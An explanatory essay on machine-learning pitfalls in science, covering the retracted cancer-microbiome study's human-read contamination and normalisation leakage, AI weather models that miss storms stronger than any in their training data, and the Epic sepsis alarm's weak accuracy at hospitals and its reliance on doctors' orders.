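When a laboratory sequences a tumour, it reads mostly human DNA, but also the DNA of any bacteria or viruses in the sample. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues looked for this microbial DNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of sequences from 33 types of cancer. They counted the short stretches of DNA, called reads, that matched each group of microbes, and trained models to identify the cancer from these counts. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate. Some worked on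 blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer. *Nature* published the study, other papers cited it more than 600 times, and it was central to the founding of the company Micronoma.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, re-analysed the data and reported two serious errors. One was that most of the "bacterial" reads were human. Poore and colleagues had started with the reads that did not match a human reference genome, but in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample remained. Poore and colleagues then compared these reads with a database of microbial genomes that lacked the human genome but included thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes, which often contain human DNA labelled as bacterial. In 156 bladder samples, the average count for *Streptococcus*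 was 560,000 in the original data and 36 in the re-analysis. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, extended the comparison to 4,550 samples and found that half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high.

The alleged leakage arose in the next step, normalisation, rather than in the wrong counts themselves. In this step, Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts to remove differences between laboratories. One of the clearest examples is *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimps. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from it, and that sample had two. After normalisation, however, 71 of the 79 samples of a rare adrenal cancer had the same value for this virus, 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low or lower. A model could therefore find 90% of these cancers by flagging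 every sample at or below that value, and almost half of the flagged samples would be this cancer, even though it made up less than 0.5% of all samples.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well models could perform using only such values. They chose 66 groups of microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every original count was zero, and trained models on the normalised values. The models had a median sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 90%. For 14 of 32 cancers, they did at least as well as the original models.

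### The reply, the retraction and the remaining dispute

The original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, defended their work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (February 2024). They pointed out that they had never given the normalisation program the type of cancer. They also trained models separately on the data from each sequencing centre, where there were no differences between centres to correct, and the raw counts gave the same accuracy as the normalised ones. This is a good argument against the claim that normalisation created the whole signal, but it does not show that the signal came from microbes, because the raw counts included the human reads.

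On that point they replied that only about 1% of the genomes in their databases were contaminated, and that they could still tell cancers apart after removing human DNA with newer methods. Ge and colleagues explain that even slight contamination matters because the human sequences in bacterial genomes are usually ones that occur in very many copies throughout human DNA, so a single one can match tens or even hundreds of thousands of reads from one sample.

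How could normalisation mark a cancer without being given its name? Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, offer an answer. Both had also worked on the 2024 reply. They examined a simpler adjustment, which divides each microbe's share of a sample by the geometric mean $g$ of all the shares in that sample and takes the logarithm. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers first add a tiny number $\varepsilon$. A microbe that is absent then gets the value

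$$\log\frac{0+\varepsilon}{g} = \log \varepsilon - \log g,$$

which depends entirely on the other microbes in the sample. In a simulation, Austin and Korem set $\varepsilon$ to one millionth. The typical $g$ was 0.018 in one group of samples and 0.0009 in the other, so the absent microbe had a value of about −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second. It separated the groups perfectly, although the calculation used no labels. The same adjustment reproduced three of the four suspicious patterns that Gihawi and colleagues had described in detail.

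Such patterns are therefore not enough to prove leakage, though Austin and Korem add that they have not ruled it out or validated the 2020 study. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, called their argument a straw man because he and his colleagues had based their case on two major errors, not on these patterns alone. The exact mechanism makes little difference to the medical claim, because even if Austin and Korem are right, the value for the shrimp virus summarized the other counts in the sample, and those counts were mostly wrong.

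*Nature* retracted the paper on June 26, 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. Expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were "no longer supported", according to the retraction notice reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). Rob Knight, who led the study, nevertheless said that its major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

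Both sides have since published cleaner datasets, and *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared them. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancers, depending on the direction of the comparison, a cancer's microbes in one dataset resembled those of the same cancer in the other more than those of different cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the patterns are biological. However, both datasets come from the same sequenced samples, so bacteria that entered the samples in a hospital or laboratory would appear in both. Both datasets detected human papillomavirus well, but neither was reliable for hepatitis B or for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that can cause stomach cancer. Some microbes clearly live in some tumours, but it is still unsettled whether most cancers have a distinctive community of them.

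### Why reviewers missed the errors

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found the civil-war errors by reading the papers. Muchlinski and colleagues did not mention that 95% of their test values were missing. Other researchers published two critiques of their paper without noticing the faulty step, and Muchlinski and colleagues responded with revised code that still contained it. Journals often don't require authors to share code with reviewers, and even when they do, rerunning an analysis takes more time than most reviewers have.

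The cancer paper contained a warning sign, because some of its models relied on microbes known only from the sea, plants or extreme environments. This made Gihawi and colleagues suspicious. Their re-analysis appeared three and a half years after the original paper and was possible only because Poore and colleagues had published their data and code.

Gihawi and colleagues count more than a dozen studies by other scientists that used the faulty cancer data, some to predict how long patients would survive. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin report in *Retraction Note* that one of these teams later re-analysed its data with updated methods, could not reproduce its findings, and withdrew its paper. The teams were experts, but they over-relied on a processed dataset because it came from a respected source, just as Colaresi, Mahmood and Wang had accepted the filled-in data on civil wars.

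The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI tools make scientists especially prone to such mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it. They may think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. They may also regard the tool as objective, although it reflects its builders' choices. The first illusion fits the civil-war papers quite well, since researchers took high scores as evidence that they had learned something about war.

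But Messeri and Crockett offer a conceptual argument and do not measure how often these illusions occur. Scientists also trusted faulty datasets and misread statistics long before machine learning. To show that AI makes the problem worse, researchers would have to compare scientists who use it with similar scientists who do not, and neither the civil-war case nor the cancer case provides that comparison.

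### Checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a 21-question form called a model info sheet. Researchers must explain why the test data had no influence on training, why each input is legitimate, and why the test cases represent the population their claim is about. In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published a broader checklist called REFORMS. Its 32 questions also cover the study's aim, the quality of the data, the availability of the code, the uncertainty of the results and how far they generalize.

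There is little direct evidence that such forms prevent errors. Kapoor and Narayanan applied the info sheet to the four civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak, but they designed the form and already knew the errors. Researchers filling it in for a new paper might answer the same questions wrongly in good faith, and a reviewer without the code could not tell. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and warn that a completed form may give false assurance. They also cite a systematic review that linked a checklist to better reporting in laboratory biomedicine, but a well-reported study can still be wrong.

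A form with a question about pre-processing would have made the cancer study's team explain whether they normalised the training and test samples together, but it would not have revealed that some of the bacterial genomes in their database contained human DNA.

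## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

A weather model can pass a fair test, with no leaked answers, and still fail on a storm stronger than any in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) produced this failure on purpose by removing strong tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) from a model's training data and then using the model to forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest on the hurricane scale.

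### How a weather model steps forward

Conventional forecasts come from physics simulations. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps. The equations are the same for a light breeze and a record storm, although forecasters must approximate anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud.

An AI weather model learns the step from past weather instead. FourCastNet, the model in the experiment, takes 20 quantities such as wind, temperature and pressure at points up to 28 kilometres apart, and estimates their values six hours later:

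$$x(t+6\text{ h}) = M\big(x(t),\,\theta\big).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state of the atmosphere at time $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers adjusted in training. Each output becomes the next input, so 20 steps make a five-day forecast. Such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics simulations.

FourCastNet's training examples come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining observations with its physics model. Most AI models also take their starting conditions from physics models, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). But FourCastNet's training does not include the equations themselves. The model might still learn enough from weak storms about how wind, pressure and heat interact to forecast strong ones.

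*FourCastNet* (2022) reported that its model predicted the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Michael, a Category 5 storm of 2018. The training data contained other storms of similar strength, so this earlier success did not settle whether weather models can predict storms stronger than any in their training data.

### Removing the strong storms

The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and in ERA5 a tropical storm below 988 hPa is roughly Category 3 or stronger. Sun and colleagues used this threshold to make five training sets from the weather of 1979 to 2015:

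| Version | Weather maps removed from training |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | All maps with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same number of maps, chosen at random from those without strong storms |
| No strong Pacific storms | Maps with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Maps with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

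They trained each version five times from different random starting values, which gave 25 models. They tested the models on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that the study counted as Category 5, meaning their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023, is a typical example. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full version, and almost all from the random-removal version, reached a pressure below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster would have expected a Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake.

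The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the version trained without strong storms had some skill on the first day. Then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the crossing, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in its training data. *WIND* (2026) describes a similar drift in AI models that start from an unusually warm atmosphere. A few forecasts of the Category 5 storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

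The random-removal version did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. The training data had no examples of what a tropical cyclone does next once it is this strong. Only the inputs changed, since the same laws of physics related inputs to outcomes throughout.

### Why average scores hid the failure

The full, random-removal and no-strong-storms versions scored about the same on the usual measures of accuracy, for both global and tropical weather. They also did equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms. Even their forecasts of the Category 5 storms' paths were similar, because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

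Cyclones also cover very little of the map. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, cite a figure of about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. Suppose a model's squared error is ten times larger at those points and unchanged everywhere else. The global average of the squared error then rises by a factor of

$$0.995 \times 1 + 0.005 \times 10 = 1.045,$$

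and its square root, the usual score, rises by only 2.2%. A developer could easily miss such a small difference between two models, or accept it in exchange for a slight improvement in ordinary weather.

### What carried over from another ocean

The versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin did much better. They predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm in that basin, and the predicted pressure for many fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, the version without strong Pacific storms matched the full one. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a model could have learned that such storms occur only in certain places. These versions still trailed the full one, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

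The version trained without strong tropical storms still had many examples of pressure below 988 hPa, from winter storms in the middle latitudes, but they did not help. Winter storms there draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. The training data need to include a storm that works in the same way, not just one with the same pressure.

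A plausible remedy is to build more physics into the model. Sun and colleagues checked one law, which holds in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

The left side is the inward pull of the pressure difference, where $g$ is gravity, $Z$ the height of a surface of equal pressure and $r$ the distance from the storm's centre. The right side is the outward effect of the circling wind $V$ and the Earth's rotation, $f$. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts violated this law whether or not the training data included strong storms. The violation therefore cannot explain why only one version failed, and enforcing the law might not fix that version.

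The experiment covers one kind of extreme weather and one fairly old model, which the researchers chose partly because retraining it takes little computing power. They expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in the same way, but they did not test this.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues looked for the same failure in real forecasts in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For each month and each point on land, they used the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting every grid point and time separately.

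Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly outperformed ECMWF's physics model for 2020 weather overall. But for record-breaking weather, the physics model had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models' forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme values in their training data.

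There is another explanation for the growing error. These AI models issue a single forecast, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of all the outcomes that are still possible. Suppose a day's temperature differs from normal by $T = m + e$, where $m$ is predictable and $e$ is not, and the two are independent and normally distributed around zero. The best average forecast is $m$. On days when the temperature turns out to be $t$ degrees above normal, that forecast has an average value of

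$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid T=t] = t\,\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the two parts. If 20% of the variance is unpredictable, the forecast is on average 2 degrees too low on a day 10 degrees above normal, and 3 degrees too low on a day 15 degrees above. The shortfall grows with the extreme even though the forecast is ideal and has no cap.

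In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds that it is unfair to compare an average with a single run of a physics model. Averaging explains the AI models' growing error, but not all of the physics model's advantage. If a physics run were a random draw from the same possible outcomes, it would fall short by the same amount on average.

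The choice of reference data explains more. Zhang and colleagues scored most of the AI forecasts against ERA5, but the physics forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 in *Beyond the record*, scoring all the models against each reference in turn. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than the physics model against ERA5, but larger errors against the operational analysis. For wind records, the physics model had smaller errors against both references. The evidence of a weakness in these AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

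### Newer and hybrid models

Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each show one possible outcome, so they do not have to predict an average. Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with records. Wessel and colleagues tested two of Google's, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. They counted how often the temperature exceeded every forecast in the ensemble:

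| Ensemble | Share of heat records above every forecast, 12 to 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | 39% to 45% |
| ECMWF physics model after statistical correction | 9% to 16% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9% to 17% |
| GenCast | 11% to 21% |

Most of the physics model's misses came from a bias that a simple correction based on past errors could remove. Even after this correction, the AI models gave better probabilities. Three days ahead, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome was 24% smaller for WeatherNext 2 and 21% smaller for GenCast than for the uncorrected physics ensemble. The correction reduced the ensemble's figure by 14%. When the forecasts were checked against weather station measurements, the advantage at this range shrank to 10% for WeatherNext 2 and 7% for GenCast.

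Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, with mixed results for wind. The evidence is thin for records broken by the largest margins, which included only 28 cases of heat. In two-day forecasts of such heat, WeatherNext 2 scored far better than the physics ensemble, but mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Its error on the 28 cases themselves was 18% larger. However, comparing errors only on those cases favours the physics ensemble, because it predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred.

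Newer models still predict the paths of tropical cyclones better than their strength. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble did. However, both FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Hurricane specialists already rely on such models. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts so far that year. But the removal experiment showed that a model can predict a storm's path well and still miss its strength.

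Hybrid systems combine AI and physics models. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrids. In one hybrid, researchers supplied a regional physics model with large-scale conditions from the AI model Pangu-Weather. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, this extended useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. Messori, Lau and colleagues still favour physics models for record-breaking events. However, they reviewed only journal articles, and nearly all the tests of such events in those articles used AI models that issue a single forecast.

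### A shift made on purpose

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. Messori and colleagues discuss the 2024 Dubai rainfall, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model still forecast it up to eight days ahead, possibly because they had trained on similar events in other regions. Good forecasts of record heat therefore don't contradict the failure on Category 5 storms, since a temperature that breaks the record in London may be common in Seville.

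To find out whether newer models can produce storms more extreme than any they were trained on, researchers would have to retrain them without the most extreme examples. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes such a test of StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still produced storms more extreme than any left in its training data. But they had instructed it to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to work out from the current weather that one is coming.

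Sun and colleagues could attribute FourCastNet's failure to the missing storms because they changed little else. The version with data removed at random had the same design and the same amount of training data, and was tested on the same 20 cyclones. Hospital data rarely allow such a comparison. When a hospital adopts a sepsis alarm built elsewhere, its patients, equipment, record-keeping and treatment may all differ from those in the training data, and researchers cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which difference caused it.

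## A hospital sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and patients are more likely to survive if they receive antibiotics and fluids early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, released a model to warn staff before sepsis develops. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their hospital's patients, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

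### From patient record to alarm

The Epic Sepsis Model uses logistic regression, like the simpler forecasts of civil war. Epic fitted it to pooled records from three healthcare organizations. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model converts the data in a patient's record, including any antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

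Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score represents a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Taken literally, a score of 6 means that 94 of 100 such patients will not develop it in that time.

### The test at Michigan

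Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The published counts work out as follows:

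| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm went off in 18% of stays. Its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83%, and 6.6% of the stays involved sepsis. These three numbers determine the positive predictive value:

$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.066}{0.33 \times 0.066 + 0.17 \times 0.934} \approx 0.12.$$

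The numerator is the share of all stays with a correct alarm, about 2%. The second term in the denominator is the share with a false alarm, about 16%. Stays without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to 1, so a false-alarm rate of 17% among stays without sepsis was enough to make seven of every eight alarms false. If the model had caught all 2,552 cases and raised the same number of false alarms, its positive predictive value would still have been only 29%.

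Many of the correct alarms were also unnecessary. Only 183 were for patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 hospital stays with an alarm.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company objected that Michigan's low threshold had produced more false alarms. But with a higher threshold, the system would have missed even more cases, and its AUROC would have been the same. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

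An inaccurate alarm could still save lives, for example by making staff think of sepsis more often. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with them. But hospitals that introduce an alarm may also improve their care in other ways, so this does not prove that the alarms saved lives.

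### When sepsis begins, and which scores count

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures exists partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team counted cases that met public-health surveillance criteria, or that had a diagnosis code combined with signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of one another.

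Even a careful definition may place the start of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. A model could therefore predict sepsis several hours before a patient meets the definition and still be too late to help.

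Researchers must also decide which of a patient's many scores to count. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares three ways to do this, using a different model and 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. When the researchers counted every hourly score and asked whether sepsis followed within six hours, AUROC was 0.67. When they used one score per patient, taken six hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, six hours before their record ended, AUROC was 0.61.

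The third method takes each patient's highest score, as the Michigan study did. It gave about the same result as the first, but AUROC rose by 0.08 when the researchers shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the time that the others had spent in intensive care before developing sepsis. A longer record contains more scores, so it is more likely to contain a high one by chance. If each hourly score of a patient without sepsis had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, 21% of one-day stays and 70% of five-day stays would have a false alarm.

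### Inputs that reveal what doctors already suspect

The most serious problem is that the model may have learned to detect sepsis from the orders of doctors who already suspected it. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, a blood culture to look for bacteria, or a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. An antibiotic order therefore predicts sepsis well, but an alarm based on it gives the doctor no new information.

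To measure this effect, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 stays at Michigan and calculated the accuracy of Epic's model three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
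| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a positive predictive value of 5% is no better than choosing patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

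However, the last row does not prove that the model depended entirely on doctors' orders. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar data, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The harder task probably explains much of the fall for Epic's model, but its larger drop suggests that it also relied on the doctors' suspicions.

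The first two rows also help explain the dispute with Epic. At one hospital, with the same definition of sepsis, the choice of scores changed the AUROC by 0.25, more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

### Differences between hospitals

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four American health systems, using the same definition and method, and reported AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An earlier comparison of nine hospitals, which the university describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Hellmeier and colleagues point out that a hospital could change the alarm threshold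 but had little opportunity to refit the model to its own patients.

### COVID-19 and the decision to switch the alarm off

In spring 2020, the patients changed within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alarms before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
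|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alarms per day, at most one per patient | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alarm | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. That alone would have raised the share of patients with an alarm, but not the number of alarms. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alarm, the share would have risen to only 14% (953 alarms among 6,634 patients). The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker or whose model inputs resembled those of sepsis patients.

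Nurses at Michigan reported more alarms than they could manage, and the hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which Singh co-wrote, attributes the false alarms to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now come from a virus, which would make this a concept shift.

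The explanation is plausible, but the alarm counts cannot confirm it, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the model distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. Many of the extra alarms may therefore have been for patients who were in danger. Switching the alarm off could still have been sensible, because staff had limited time and many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

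### How a successful alarm spoils its own data

A model can also cause a shift itself. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a warning pattern in their records and 1,000 do not. A new model flags everyone with the pattern, and the extra treatment they receive halves their deaths:

| | Deaths with the pattern | Deaths without it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
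| With the alarm | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.60 |

The alarm has saved 200 lives, but the model now appears less accurate. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, the retrained model will assign the pattern a 20% risk of death instead of 40%. With an alarm threshold of 30%, it will no longer flag these patients. If doctors then stop giving the extra treatment, deaths will return to 400.

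Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this process with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. A model that predicted death but was built after the hospital had begun using one that predicted kidney injury lost 8% to 15%, because preventing kidney injury also prevented some deaths. These figures depend on assumptions about doctors' behaviour and the treatment's effects, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

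A fall in AUROC can therefore be a good sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case in which doctors used to treat nobody and now treat only the patients whom a model rates as high-risk. If the mix of patients stays the same, a fall in AUROC means the treatment helped, and a rise means it did harm.

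This effect does not explain the poor result at Michigan. Wong, Otles and colleagues excluded the hospital stays in which staff could have received an alarm, so the model's alarms were unlikely to have changed the outcomes it was predicting.

### Better results from newer models

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and hospitals can refit it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared it with the first version in 227,091 hospital visits, setting each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

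| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Unlike the first version at Michigan, the second also performed well on predictions made before staff had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct sepsis predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order.

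These results may be somewhat too favourable. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and at Michigan these made up 30% of the sepsis cases. The definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics. An alarm that prompted staff to order them could make more patients meet the definition, making the model seem more accurate than it was. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived.

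Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by testing the second version at three hospitals near Boston with its scores hidden from staff. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. When they checked hour by hour whether the scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alarms for every correct one.

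Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found much better AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. One possible reason is that their hospitals had refitted the model, while those near Boston had not. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results. That average leaves out any accuracy a model gains by predicting higher risk soon after patients arrive, when sepsis is more common.

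Other sepsis models have also worked well outside the hospital that built them. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a 2025 test of Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University Hospital. Valan and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system, Summa Health. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, calls the model's performance across health systems strong but notes that such results remain uncommon. Emergency departments may be an easier setting, because sepsis that begins outside hospital tends to be easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a stay.

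By August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first version of Epic's sepsis model, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### Monitoring an alarm in use

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use. According to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, Dolin and colleagues found that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring them after release.

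Hellmeier and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that makes medical AI, propose testing a model on each hospital's past records and refitting it where necessary. The hospital would then repeat the test on a fixed schedule and after safety incidents or changes in equipment or procedures. This would help with differences between hospitals and with gradual changes in patients. But once doctors act on the alarm, their actions affect the outcomes in the new records, so both the test and the refitting can go wrong.

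*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses avoiding this by hiding the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and measuring its accuracy on them. The comparison would be fair, but patients without the alarm might be treated too late, and this objection is stronger the more useful the alarm is. Running a new model silently before launch avoids the dilemma, because staff do not yet rely on it. But a silent trial cannot show whether doctors will act on the correct alarms and dismiss the false ones.

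## Doctors who followed wrong advice from a chatbot

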